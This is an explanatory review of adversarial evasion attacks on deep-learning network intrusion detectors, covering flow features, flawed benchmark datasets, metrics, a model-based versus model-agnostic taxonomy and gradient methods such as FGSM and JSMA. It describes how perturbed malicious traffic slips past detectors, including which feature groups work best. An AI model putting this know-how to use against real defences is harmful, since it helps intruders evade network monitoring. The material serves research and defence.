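# Model-based and model-agnostic adversarial attacks on deep-learning intrusion detection systems

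## How neural intrusion detectors work and how attacks on them are measured

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is software that monitors network traffic and flags what looks malicious. Many recently proposed systems use neural networks, and a small, deliberate change to malicious traffic can make such a network classify it as benign. These attacks are either model-based, which compute the change from a particular model's internals, or model-agnostic, which use the same procedure whatever the classifier is. To judge either kind, one needs to know what input the detector receives and what a published success rate measures.

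Older detectors look for signatures, which are recorded patterns of known attacks, such as a particular sequence of bytes. Anomaly-based detectors instead model normal behaviour and flag departures from it. According to *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues, 2024), signatures raise few false alarms but need updating and miss any attack that nobody has recorded yet, while anomaly-based detection can catch new attacks but raises more false alarms. Learned detectors replace the hand-written list of signatures with a function fitted to examples of traffic. Operators have been slower than researchers to trust learned detectors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025), a survey of 89 public datasets, notes that only a fraction of monitoring teams relied on machine learning in the early 2020s.

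### From packets to an alert

When a laptop fetches a web page, its packets and the server's replies share the same two IP addresses, two port numbers and transport protocol. A program called a flow exporter groups packets that share these five values into a flow. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen examined the source code of one such exporter, CICFlowMeter, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*. CICFlowMeter opens a flow when a packet belongs to no active flow, and closes it when the connection ends or a timeout expires (120 seconds in the dataset they studied). It then writes one row of 83 features, including the flow's duration, the number of packets sent, the average gap between packets and the length of the longest packet.

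The row records how the connection behaved but not the content of the page, so encryption has little effect on flow-based detectors. The feature space (the table of rows) is also separate from the traffic space (the packets themselves), so a change that is easy to make in the table may be impossible to produce with real packets.

Before training, a careful researcher deletes the addresses and timestamps. In a laboratory capture the attacker's address gives the answer away, and a model that latches onto it has learned nothing about attacks. The remaining numbers need rescaling, because a packet count of 9 and a byte count in the millions would otherwise enter the same sum. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, takes a signed logarithm of each feature $x$ and then standardises it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the training data:

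$$z = \frac{\text{sign}(x)\,\ln(1+|x|) - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose the laptop sent 999 bytes, and that $\mu$ is 5 and $\sigma$ is 3.2 for that column. The natural logarithm of $999 + 1$ is about 6.91, so the network receives $(6.91 - 5)/3.2 \approx 0.60$.

The network turns the whole row of such values into a single score, and the detector raises an alert when the score exceeds a threshold. Zaro sets the threshold so that 1% of a held-back sample of 20,000 benign flows score above it, which accepts roughly one false alarm per hundred harmless connections. To evade the detector, an attacker only has to get a malicious flow's score below the threshold, even if the flow doesn't otherwise resemble harmless traffic.

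### Classifiers and autoencoders

Most neural detectors are supervised classifiers trained on flows labelled either "benign" or "attack", or with the name of each attack type. The simplest design is the multilayer perceptron, in which each layer computes $f(Wa+b)$, where $a$ is the previous layer's output, $W$ is a matrix of weights, $b$ is a vector and $f$ is a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ by gradient descent, which computes how the error changes with each weight and steps in the direction that reduces it. Model-based attacks use the same calculus to compute how a small change in each input changes the detector's score.

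Convolutional networks slide small filters along the input and respond to local patterns. Zaro's network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, followed by a fully connected layer. Convolution is a slightly odd choice for a row of flow statistics, since the order of the columns is mostly arbitrary. It makes more sense when the input is a grid with one row per packet, as in LUCID, which detects denial-of-service attacks (attempts to overwhelm a server) and extracts ten features from each of the first packets of a flow. Recurrent networks, usually long short-term memory (LSTM) networks, process packets or flows in order and carry a running state from one to the next.

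All of these need labels, and Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018), in *Kitsune*, object that labels are expensive, that normal traffic differs from one network to another, and that nobody can collect every possible attack in advance. Kitsune, their detector, has become the common example of the alternative, the autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that training pushes to reproduce its own input after squeezing it through a narrow middle layer. If it has trained only on normal traffic, it reproduces normal traffic well and unfamiliar traffic badly. The score is the reconstruction error, the root mean square of the differences between the $n$ input values $x_i$ and their reconstructions $y_i$:

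$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

In Mirsky and colleagues' basic scheme, the detector stores the largest reconstruction error $\phi$ from training and raises an alert when a new error reaches $\phi\beta$, where $\beta$ is a sensitivity setting of at least 1. A single unusual but harmless item in the training traffic can therefore leave the threshold permanently too high. Kitsune itself divides the features among many small autoencoders and feeds their errors into a final one, and it is light enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Detectors of this type have no "attack" class to steer away from, so an attacker has to make malicious traffic easy to reconstruct.

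### Evasion, poisoning and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a trained model misclassify it. An evasion attack uses such inputs to get malicious traffic past a trained detector. A poisoning attack tampers with the training data so that the trained model is faulty. A detector that trains on its own network's live traffic, as Kitsune does, is an obvious target for poisoning, but poisoning has its own literature and defences. Model-based and model-agnostic attacks, as the terms are used here, are both forms of evasion.

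An attacker who can change an input without limit can always get it misclassified, so experiments limit the size of the change with a perturbation budget, usually written $\epsilon$. If $\delta_i$ is the change to feature $i$, the L-infinity norm is the largest single change, $\max_i|\delta_i|$, and the L2 norm is the straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Shifting 42 features by 0.2 each gives an L-infinity norm of 0.2 and an L2 norm of about 1.3. Shifting one feature by 1.3 gives the same L2 norm, but the L-infinity norm is then 1.3, more than six times a budget of 0.2.

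The same budget can allow very different changes in packets and bytes, depending on how a study scales its features. For the laptop's 999 bytes, adding 0.2 to the scaled value multiplies the count by $e^{0.2\times3.2}$, about 1.9. That is also the median factor Zaro reports at $\epsilon=0.2$ across the 42 features (out of 82) that an attacker could plausibly control. The median factor is 1.18 at 0.05 and 5.0 at 0.5, which Zaro keeps only as a stress test because the change is so large. If a study instead scales every feature to between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.2 is a fifth of the feature's whole range in the training data, which can be a huge change if that data includes a few enormous transfers.

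### Four datasets and their faults

Nearly all of this research uses the same few public datasets. Goldschmidt and Chudá downloaded and measured them, counting the label as a feature.

| Dataset | Traffic captured | Size | Features | Origin of the traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 1998 | about 148,000 records | 43 | Emulated military network |
| CTU-13 | 2011 | 20.6 million two-way flows | 15 | University network, with real malware |
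| UNSW-NB15 | 2015 | 2.54 million flows | 49 | Emulated small network |
| CIC-IDS2017 | 2017 | 3.1 million flows | 79 | Emulated small network |

*Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* recounts that researchers released NSL-KDD in 2009 to repair an earlier dataset, KDD Cup 1999. Its traffic comes from a 1998 emulation of an Air Force base, so an adversarial attack that defeats a detector on NSL-KDD has disguised intrusions from 1998. Critics have found artefacts and labelling problems in this family of datasets for years. Goldschmidt and Chudá report that NSL-KDD is no longer a recommended benchmark, though many recent studies still use it.

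Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, found that two features of UNSW-NB15 separate its benign and malicious flows with 98% accuracy. These features, the protocol and the time-to-live value (a counter that limits how many routers a packet may cross), don't have much to do with how the attacks work. The paper then compared AJSMA, a published model-based attack that respects constraints among the features, with a crude substitution of benign-looking values in the feature table, which requires no access to any model. AJSMA succeeded every time against the network whose gradients it used, 79% of the time against other neural networks and 16.6% of the time against a decision tree. The substitution succeeded every time against all of them. Flood and colleagues could not reproduce the original evaluation exactly, but the gap between the two attacks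 is too wide for that to matter much. A high success rate on UNSW-NB15 may therefore result more from flaws in the dataset than from the strength of the attack.

CIC-IDS2017 is the most heavily audited of the four. A TCP connection ends only when both sides have sent a closing packet, but CICFlowMeter closed the flow after the first one. The remaining packets became separate flows with the same label as the original connection. Engelen and colleagues (2021) found that these meaningless fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. Labels were assigned by address and clock time, so a connection counted as an attack even if the attacker never sent any data. Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than a fifth of the original traces.

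Correcting CIC-IDS2017 does not fix all of its problems. Every denial-of-service attack in it hits the same web page, and Flood and colleagues matched LUCID's performance with a random forest (a vote among decision trees) that used three features. Zaro started from a corrected release and still had to discard 384,774 of 2.1 million flows as duplicates or contradictions. *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024) reports that even the patched CICFlowMeter lacks the standard timeout for long-running flows, so its rows differ from what monitoring equipment on a real network would produce. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) documents studies that merge, drop or thin out the attack classes in different ways, so two results reported on CIC-IDS2017 may come from different data.

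CTU-13 contains real botnet traffic, the communications of machines under an attacker's remote control, recorded while malware ran inside a university network. Because the background traffic is also real, nobody can certify that it is free of malicious activity. The malware is also old, dating from 2011.

### What the numbers count

Testing a detector produces four counts: malicious flows flagged, malicious flows missed, benign flows flagged and benign flows passed. Accuracy is the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of malicious flows that it flags. The evasion rate is the share of malicious flows flagged before an adversarial attack that pass as benign after it.

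Accuracy is the least reliable of the three measures, and it can be misleadingly high or low. The first two rows below start from an example in Goldschmidt and Chudá, in which there is one attack for every hundred benign flows and the detector catches 99% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%. The other figures are invented.

| Test set | Attacks flagged | Attacks missed | Benign flagged | Benign passed | Accuracy | Detection rate |
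|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare attacks, unaltered | 99 | 1 | 100 | 9,900 | 99.0% | 99% |
| Rare attacks, attacks altered | 9 | 91 | 100 | 9,900 | 98.1% | 9% |
| Balanced, unaltered | 4,950 | 50 | 50 | 4,950 | 99.0% | 99% |
| Balanced, all flows altered | 4,700 | 300 | 3,950 | 1,050 | 57.5% | 94% |

When attacks are rare, the detector now misses 90 of the 99 attacks it used to catch, an evasion rate of 91%. But its accuracy drops by less than one percentage point, because nearly all the flows are benign and unmodified.

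In the balanced set, the experimenter perturbed every row, including benign ones, and accuracy fell by more than forty points. Very little of that drop comes from evasion. If the 50 attack flows missed at the start stay missed, only 250 of the 4,950 attacks initially detected now escape detection, or about 5%. The rest of the drop comes from false alarms on benign traffic, which an intruder trying to evade detection would have no reason to alter. Flooding operators with false alarms can also be an attack, but it is a different one from evasion. Accuracy can also exaggerate evasion when a detector classifies attacks by type. If it mistakes a perturbed denial-of-service flow for a port scan, accuracy falls even though the detector still raises an alert.

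Published studies use different metrics, so their attacks often can't be compared directly. In *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, Alatwi and Morisset (2021) reviewed 61 studies and found results reported as accuracy, recall, detection rate, evasion rate and other metrics.

A detection rate that pools all attack types can hide failures on rare ones. Zaro's cleaned data contain 171,634 unique denial-of-service flows and 104 unique web attacks, so on the full data an attack that hid every web intrusion would barely change the overall rate. The baseline rate, measured on unperturbed flows, also depends on how the data are split. Researchers usually split flows at random into training and test sets, which puts near-identical flows from the same attack session in both. Zaro's convolutional detector caught 99.9% of known attacks under such a split. When it was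 trained on the earliest 70% of each traffic type and tested on the latest 30%, it caught 96.2%, and its false alarm rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%.

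## What makes an attack model-based or model-agnostic

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is an early and widely used attack on neural networks. It computes the gradient, which is how fast the model's error changes with each input feature, and moves every feature one fixed step in the direction that increases the error. An attacker with a copy of the target detector can compute the gradient on it directly, while an attacker without one can train a different model, compute the gradient on that, and hope the altered network flow also fools the target. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks against Intrusion Detection Systems* lists FGSM as a white-box attack in its general overview and again among the black-box attacks on intrusion detectors. Both listings are correct, because white-box and black-box describe whether the attacker knows the target's internals, and the same algorithm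 can run in either situation.

"Model-based" and "model-agnostic" describe an attack's algorithm. A model-based attack computes its changes from the gradients or parameters of a specific model, either the target or a substitute that the attacker trains to stand in for it. A model-agnostic attack follows the same procedure for any classifier and uses at most the classifier's outputs. These are working definitions. The two terms are not an established pair, and surveys of the field sort attacks in other ways.

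### How surveys sort attacks

Most surveys classify attacks by the attacker's circumstances. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses four criteria: the stage of learning attacked and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. *A Comprehensive Review* (2026) uses nearly the same criteria for intrusion detection. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, keep the attacker's knowledge and the stage of learning, and add whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label and whether the method takes one step or many. Saini, Chennamaneni and Sawyerr (2024), in *A Review of the Duality of Adversarial Learning in Network Intrusion*, classify attacks by kind (poisoning, evasion or reverse engineering of the model) and by three levels of attacker knowledge.

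None of these criteria separates model-based attacks from model-agnostic ones. The number of steps comes closest to describing the attack's algorithm, but both a gradient method and a random search can take one step or many. Whether the attacker wants a particular wrong label matters little for evasion, because a malicious flow gets past the detector only if it is labeled "benign".

Every survey uses the attacker's knowledge as a criterion, but the surveys draw the boundaries differently. NIST defines white-box attackers as knowing everything about the system, including its training data, and black-box attackers as knowing little or nothing, though they may be able to submit queries. Gray-box covers the range between them. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, divide an attacker's knowledge into four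 parts: the detector's responses, the model, the training data and the features the model uses. Their own attacker, which they call black-box, has some of the training data and can guess some of the features, but has neither the model nor its responses. NIST might well call this attacker gray-box, since its examples of gray-box knowledge include having similar data and knowing the feature representation. *A Comprehensive Review* counts a limited number of queries as gray-box access, while NIST treats queries as a capability that black-box attackers may have. Readers therefore have to check what knowledge and access each experiment gave its attacker.

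The surveys also subdivide black-box attacks. In a query attack, the attacker submits inputs to the target and uses its outputs. Score-based methods use a numerical score, such as 0.75, while decision-based methods use only the final label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes a change to the input using another model, then tries the changed input on the target. The table compares three works on intrusion detection, two already mentioned and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026), with three on classifiers in general: *Back in Black* (2021), *BlackboxBench* (2023) and *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021).

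| Source | Division of attacks without internal knowledge | Place of substitute attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Query; non-query | Non-query, except that copying the target through queries counts as query |
| elShehaby and Matrawy | Query (score or decision); non-query (blind or transfer) | Query if the target labels the substitute's data, otherwise non-query |
| Ennaji and colleagues | Query; decision-boundary; transfer; randomised or gradient-free | Transfer |
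| *Back in Black* | Transfer; score; decision; non-traditional | Transfer |
| *BlackboxBench* | Decision; score; transfer | Transfer |
| *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* | Decision-based attacks split into transfer, random-walk and others | Decision-based |

Surveys disagree about how to classify substitute attacks because these attacks have two stages. The attacker first obtains labels for the substitute's training data, possibly from the target, and then uses the trained substitute to compute adversarial changes. The classification depends on whether a survey focuses on the first stage, in which the attacker may read the target's labels, or the second, which is a gradient attack on another model.

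Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a paper on image classifiers, come closer to classifying the algorithm. They sort attacks by the information each uses into gradient-based, score-based, transfer-based (which use a substitute built from training data) and decision-based (which use only the final decision). They prefer these names to the older "white-box" and "oracle" because "oracle" leaves open what information the attacker gets. They place one earlier attack, which trained its substitute on labels observed from the target, between the transfer and decision categories.

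Among work on intrusion detection, *AMDS* (2026) comes closest to a two-way split. It tests a defence against seven attacks, calling five of them gradient-based and two "distribution shift". The distribution-shift attacks are model-agnostic because they use no classifier. One adds random noise to each feature in proportion to that feature's spread in the training data, and the other adds a fixed offset of 5% of the standard deviation. Four of the five gradient-based attacks are model-based, including FGSM and its multi-step variant, projected gradient descent (PGD). The fifth, SPSA, is model-agnostic under the working definitions because it estimates the gradient from 100 queries, without access to the model's internals.

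### Three meanings of "model-agnostic"

Researchers use "agnostic" for more than one property, and an attack can have one of these properties without the others.

In its weakest sense, "agnostic" means that an attack needs no access to the model's internals. Brendel and colleagues use the word this way when they describe score-based attacks as "more agnostic" than gradient-based ones. Such an attack can still depend heavily on the target, because it may submit thousands of queries and use the replies to adjust each change.

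In a stricter sense, a model-agnostic attack would need no contact with the target. Zhang and colleagues put such attacks in their non-query category, where the attacker receives no feedback. Their examples include random changes to four features of botnet traffic. An attacker outside the network may have no alternative, since Zhang and colleagues argue, as do elShehaby and Matrawy, that outsiders cannot normally read an intrusion detector's output.

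"Model-agnostic" can also mean that an attack works across many models. Zhang and colleagues describe their attack, ETA, as "model-agnostic (cross-model)", meaning that its adversarial examples should fool neural networks, decision trees and other classifiers. To produce those examples, ETA trains a substitute made of several models. Merzouk (2024) similarly calls a defence model-agnostic when it cleans incoming data before classification and does not require retraining the detector.

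The working definition takes the first meaning and adds that the procedure must stay the same from one classifier to another. It leaves out contact with the target, which is a matter of access that an experimenter can vary separately. It also leaves out success across models, usually called transfer, because that is a result, and including it would make an attack's category depend on which detectors were tested. For example, the gradient attack that Flood and colleagues examined transferred well to other neural networks but poorly to a decision tree. If transfer were part of the definition, the attack would count as fairly agnostic in a study of neural networks and hardly agnostic in a study that included trees, although its algorithm was the same in both.

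ETA therefore counts as a model-based attack here, despite its own description, because it tailors its changes to a particular substitute.

### One flow, five attacks

An invented detector small enough to work through by hand makes the difference concrete. It reads a flow's duration, packet size and packet rate, each scaled to between 0 and 1. It multiplies them by the weights $w=(-1,-2,5)$, adds a bias of $-2.1$, and converts the total $z$ into a score with the sigmoid function:

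$$z = w\cdot x - 2.1, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The detector raises an alert when the score is above 0.5, which happens exactly when $z$ is above 0. The malicious flow is $x=(0.2, 0.3, 0.8)$, a short connection that sends small packets at a high rate. For this flow, $z=-0.2-0.6+4.0-2.1=1.1$ and the score is 0.75, so the detector flags it. The attacker may change each feature by at most 0.2 and has to lower $z$ by more than 1.1.

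| Attack | Information used | Altered flow | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | The detector's weights | (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.38 | Passes as benign |
| Substitute | The weights of another model | (0.4, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.57 | Alert |
| Score queries | Six scores from the detector | (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) | 0.38 | Passes as benign |
| Random signs | None | One of eight | Varies | Passes in 2 of 8 cases |
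| Move towards benign mean | Average harmless flow | (0.32, 0.42, 0.60) | 0.44 | Passes as benign |

**True gradient.** For this detector, each component of the score's gradient has the same sign as the corresponding weight. The score therefore falls when the attacker raises duration and packet size, which have negative weights, and lowers packet rate, which has a positive weight. Changing each feature by the full budget of 0.2 reduces $z$ by $0.2\times(1+2+5)=1.6$, to $-0.5$, which is the largest reduction possible within the budget.

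**Substitute.** Suppose the attacker has no access to the detector and trains a substitute with weights $(-1, 1, 4)$. Its signs are right for duration and packet rate but wrong for packet size. The attacker therefore makes the packets smaller, and this change alone raises the real detector's score. Overall, the score falls by $0.2\times(1-2+5)=0.8$ instead of 1.6, and the flow stays above the threshold.

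Real substitute models can fail for similar reasons. Ennaji and colleagues write that transfer often fails on network traffic because the two models' data differ in how features are distributed and how they depend on one another. Zhang and colleagues add that neural networks make poor substitutes when the target is a decision tree.

**Score queries.** An attacker who can read the detector's score does not need its weights. The attacker submits the flow twice for each feature, first with that feature raised by 0.1 and then with it lowered by 0.1. The scores are 0.73 and 0.77 for duration, 0.71 and 0.79 for packet size, and 0.83 and 0.65 for packet rate. The lower score in each pair shows which way to change that feature, so six queries recover all three of the gradient's signs and lead to the same altered flow as the true gradient. With the 77 features that *AMDS* reports for one of its datasets,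 this would take 154 queries.

These six queries would be useless if the detector returned only a label, because all six scores are above 0.5 and every reply would be "attack". Decision-based methods have to change the input enough to flip the label and then search for the point where it flips. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues, for example, starts from an input that the model already misclassifies and moves it step by step towards the original, keeping only the steps that leave it misclassified.

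**Random signs.** Raising or lowering each of three features by 0.2 gives eight possible changes. The two that lower the packet rate and raise the packet size succeed, whether duration goes up or down, because its weight is too small to matter. An attacker who picks one of the eight at random has a 25% chance of success and, without feedback, can't tell whether it worked.

**Moving towards the benign mean.** The attacker records harmless traffic and computes its average, $(0.5, 0.6, 0.3)$. Moving the malicious flow 40% of the way there changes the packet rate by 0.2, the most the budget allows, and the total falls to $-0.26$. The attacker has not trained or queried any model. The attack works here because it changes each feature in the same direction as the true-gradient attack, but the directions may not agree in other cases. A detector that relies on an unusual combination of features could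 still flag a flow whose individual values had all moved towards the average.

The ranking changes if a different detector scores the same flows. Suppose this detector gives a score of 1 when the packet rate is above 0.65 and 0 otherwise. A small change in any feature leaves the score at 1, so the gradient is zero and gives a true-gradient attack no direction to move in. The six queries also fail, because packet rates of 0.7 and 0.9 both score 1. The substitute attack's flow, which the original detector flagged, now passes because its packet rate is 0.6. The flow moved towards the benign mean passes for the same reason. Half of the random changes succeed.

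Whether an attack is model-based or model-agnostic depends on what its procedure uses, and does not predict which detectors it will defeat. The attacker could run the model-agnostic query method unchanged against the new detector, but it found no adversarial examples. The substitute attack is model-based, yet it worked on a detector very different from the model used to create it.

### Algorithm and access on one grid

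An attack's algorithm and the attacker's access to the target can vary separately, so the grid below classifies attacks by both. Its rows show the algorithm and its columns show the access. The columns also separate black-box attackers who can query the target from those who cannot. NIST likewise treats the ability to query as separate from knowledge.

| | White-box: the target's internals | Black-box: the target's outputs only | Black-box: nothing from the target |
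|---|---|---|---|
| **Model-based** | FGSM or PGD on the target | Substitute that learns the target's labels; GAN whose discriminator learns the target's labels | Substitute that learns from other data, including ETA |
| **Model-agnostic** | Query or random attacks in a defender's own tests | Gradient estimation from scores; boundary search; genetic search; reinforcement learning | Random changes; moves towards benign traffic |

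The lower left cell covers cases where someone has the model but attacks it without using its gradient. A defender with a tree-based detector has no useful gradient to compute and may test it with queries instead. A defender may also run random changes against a neural network as a baseline for judging how much a gradient attack gains from its extra information.

The grid has no gray-box column because the term covers too many situations. An attacker who knows the feature list and has similar training data but cannot query the target belongs in the right column, while one who knows the architecture and can submit queries belongs in the middle column. The grid also leaves out whether an attack changes rows in feature space or packets in traffic space, since both kinds of algorithm can do either.

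#### Substitutes

A substitute attack belongs in the model-based row however the attacker obtained the substitute, because the attacker uses that model's internals to compute the changes. The column depends on the source of the substitute's training labels. The attacker must query the target if it provides the labels, but needs no contact with it if they come from a public labeled dataset. In either case, computing a change on the trained substitute requires no further queries, so a query limit restricts only the substitute's training.

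#### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks, a generator and a discriminator, that train against each other. In an attack, the generator produces altered malicious flows and the discriminator classifies them. *A Comprehensive Review* describes a common arrangement in which the attacker sends the generator's flows to the detector and trains the discriminator on the detector's labels. The attacker then uses the discriminator's gradient to improve the generator.

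Other authors classify GAN-based attacks by how they interact with the target. Zhang and colleagues put IDSGAN, a well-known GAN-based attack on intrusion detectors, in the query category, and Brendel and colleagues mention generator networks among score-based attacks on image classifiers. Under the working definitions, these GANs are model-based when the discriminator learns the detector's labels, because it then serves as a substitute for the detector. The generator learns about the detector only through the discriminator's gradient, so if the discriminator imitates the detector badly, the generator learns to fool the discriminator rather than the detector.

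A GAN can also train without the detector, in which case its discriminator learns to tell real benign flows from generated ones instead of imitating a detector. Such an attack is a more elaborate version of moving towards the benign mean and belongs in the lower right cell. Zhang and colleagues also place one GAN attack in their non-query category, so the use of a GAN does not by itself determine how an attack should be classified.

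#### Reinforcement-learning agents

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Here an action is a change to the flow, and the agent earns a reward when the detector labels the result benign. The agent is often a neural network with gradients, but this does not make the attack model-based, because those gradients are used only to update the agent and the detector supplies only labels. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) attack image classifiers this way in *Universal Distributional Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attack with Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent uses only the target's labels to learn a probability distribution over changes. The procedure would be the same for any classifier, so it is model-agnostic.

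The distinction is less clear for agents that also train a critic, a second network that predicts the reward. When the reward is the detector's label, the critic learns to predict that label. If the agent chooses its changes by following the critic's gradient, the critic acts as a substitute for the detector, and the attack is closer to the GANs in the upper row. The attack stays model-agnostic if the critic only helps average out noise in the rewards.

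#### Estimated gradients

Gradient estimation by queries counts as model-agnostic because the attacker obtains the estimate from outputs alone and could run the same procedure on any classifier that returns a score. This is the classification a reader could most reasonably dispute, since *AMDS* calls the method gradient-based and the six queries in the worked example led to the same flow as the true gradient. The distinction from true-gradient attacks also matters for defence. Brendel and colleagues point out that random elements in a model can spoil a numerical estimate, while an attacker who has the model and uses its exact gradient faces different obstacles. A defender can also limit or watch for queries, which an attacker with a private copy of the model never sends.

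Query algorithms can also run on substitutes. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) evaluates HopSkipJump, which searches for the decision boundary using labels alone. If an attacker runs HopSkipJump on a substitute and transfers the result, the algorithm is still model-agnostic, but the result depends on how closely the substitute resembles the target.

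ETA is harder to classify. It is in the model-based row because Zhang and colleagues optimise its substitute so that the resulting adversarial changes transfer better, which requires control over the substitute's parameters. ETA also estimates gradients from the substitute's outputs, because some of the substitute's models are trees and have no usable gradient. Classified by that step alone, ETA would be model-agnostic and move down a row, but it would stay in the same column because it never queries the detector it is meant to fool.

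## Experiments with full access to the detector's gradients

Researchers often test detectors by giving the attacker a complete copy of the detector, because no attacker could know more. Most of these experiments use five methods first developed for other classifiers, mainly of images. The methods differ in how they measure the size of a change to the input, which determines whether they alter every feature slightly or a few features a lot.

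### How each method computes a change

FGSM takes a single step. If $J(\theta,x,y)$ is the error of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an input $x$ whose true label is $y$, the altered input is

$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y))$$

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so every feature with a non-zero gradient changes by exactly $\epsilon$, however little it affects the detector's loss. The method uses the whole L-infinity budget in one step and does not search for a smaller change.

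The gradient is only accurate near the starting point, and a direction that increases the error at first may reduce it further on. The basic iterative method (BIM) therefore takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$, recomputes the gradient each time, and clips the result so that no feature strays more than $\epsilon$ from its original value:

$$x^{t+1} = \text{clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta,x^t,y))\right)$$

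Projected gradient descent (PGD) is usually the same procedure started from a random point within the budget. It can also limit the L2 norm, which makes the same value of $\epsilon$ much stricter. *AMDS* used an L2 budget of 0.02 on 77 features and fooled a detector only 16.6% of the time. An L-infinity budget of 0.02 would allow an L2 distance of up to $0.02\sqrt{77}$, or about 0.18, which is nearly nine times as large.

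The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) limits the number of altered features, known as the L0 norm. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives $\partial f_j/\partial x_i$, which give how fast the score for class $j$ changes with feature $i$. If the attacker wants the label $t$ (here "benign"), raising feature $i$ helps when

$$\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i} > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} < 0$$

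Lowering the feature helps when both signs are reversed. JSMA changes the most influential features first, recomputes the table, and stops when the label flips or it reaches the limit on how many features it may change.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) has no fixed budget. It searches for the smallest change $\delta$ that works:

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_p + c\,g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\left(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

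$Z_i$ is the raw score for class $i$, before the network converts scores to probabilities. The term $g$ is positive as long as any other class scores higher than "benign", and $\kappa$ sets the margin by which "benign" should exceed the other classes. A repeated search finds the constant $c$ that balances the two goals. Experiments on detectors mostly use the L2 version, which changes many features but changes the influential ones most.

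The invented detector from the previous section shows the difference. Its weights for duration, packet size and packet rate are $-1$, $-2$ and $5$. The malicious flow's total $z$ is 1.1, and the attack has to bring it below 0. The table gives the smallest change that brings $z$ to 0 under each norm.

| Norm | Methods | Duration | Packet size | Packet rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | FGSM, BIM, PGD | +0.14 | +0.14 | −0.14 |
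| L0 | JSMA | 0 | 0 | −0.22 |
| L2 | C&W | +0.04 | +0.07 | −0.18 |

On a real detector, the L-infinity methods would also change statistics that the attacker can't control, such as how quickly the victim replies. JSMA changes fewer features, but changes each one more. Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that L2 and L-infinity budgets make little sense for traffic, because image researchers adopted them to approximate what a person would notice. They count altered features instead. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), by contrast, argues that an L-infinity limit keeps the traffic semantically valid. The limit does not guarantee this, because even a tiny change can produce an impossible flow, such as a UDP flow with a hundredth of a TCP flag.

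### Early experiments and groups of features

According to *Evaluating Deep Learning-based NIDS in Adversarial Settings*, by Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani, Rigaki showed in 2017 that FGSM and JSMA could significantly reduce the accuracy of neural detectors. In 2018, Wang tested FGSM, JSMA, C&W and DeepFool on NSL-KDD and studied which features the attacks exploited. In 2019, Clements and colleagues attacked Kitsune, whose reconstruction error an attacker can reduce by gradient descent.

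In 2022, Mohammadian and colleagues asked which kinds of features matter most. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 76 features, once on CIC-IDS2017 and once on CIC-DDoS2019, a dataset of denial-of-service attacks. They multiplied the FGSM step by a mask of ones and zeros so that the attack altered only chosen groups of features. The table shows how often the attack, with a budget of 0.01, changed a correct label to a wrong one.

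| Features altered | Number | CIC-IDS2017 | CIC-DDoS2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 38.2% | 39.8% |
| Forward, backward and flow-based | 61 | 23.3% | 36.7% |
| Forward packets | 24 | 17.4% | 27.8% |
| Packet payload | 16 | 12.6% | 4.6% |
| Backward packets | 22 | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| Timing | 27 | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| Packet headers | 14 | 0.5% | 0.01% |

The most effective single group covers forward packets, which come from the side that opened the connection. That side is often the attacker, so an attacker can influence this group. Backward packets, which come from the other side, matter less.

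The headline figure of 38.2% understates the effect on malicious traffic because it includes 2.24 million benign flows, of which 26.1% changed label. Mohammadian and colleagues' counts for the individual attack types add up to 476,352 wrong labels among 538,398 malicious flows, or 88.5%. This is not an evasion rate, because it includes attacks that the detector classified as other attacks.

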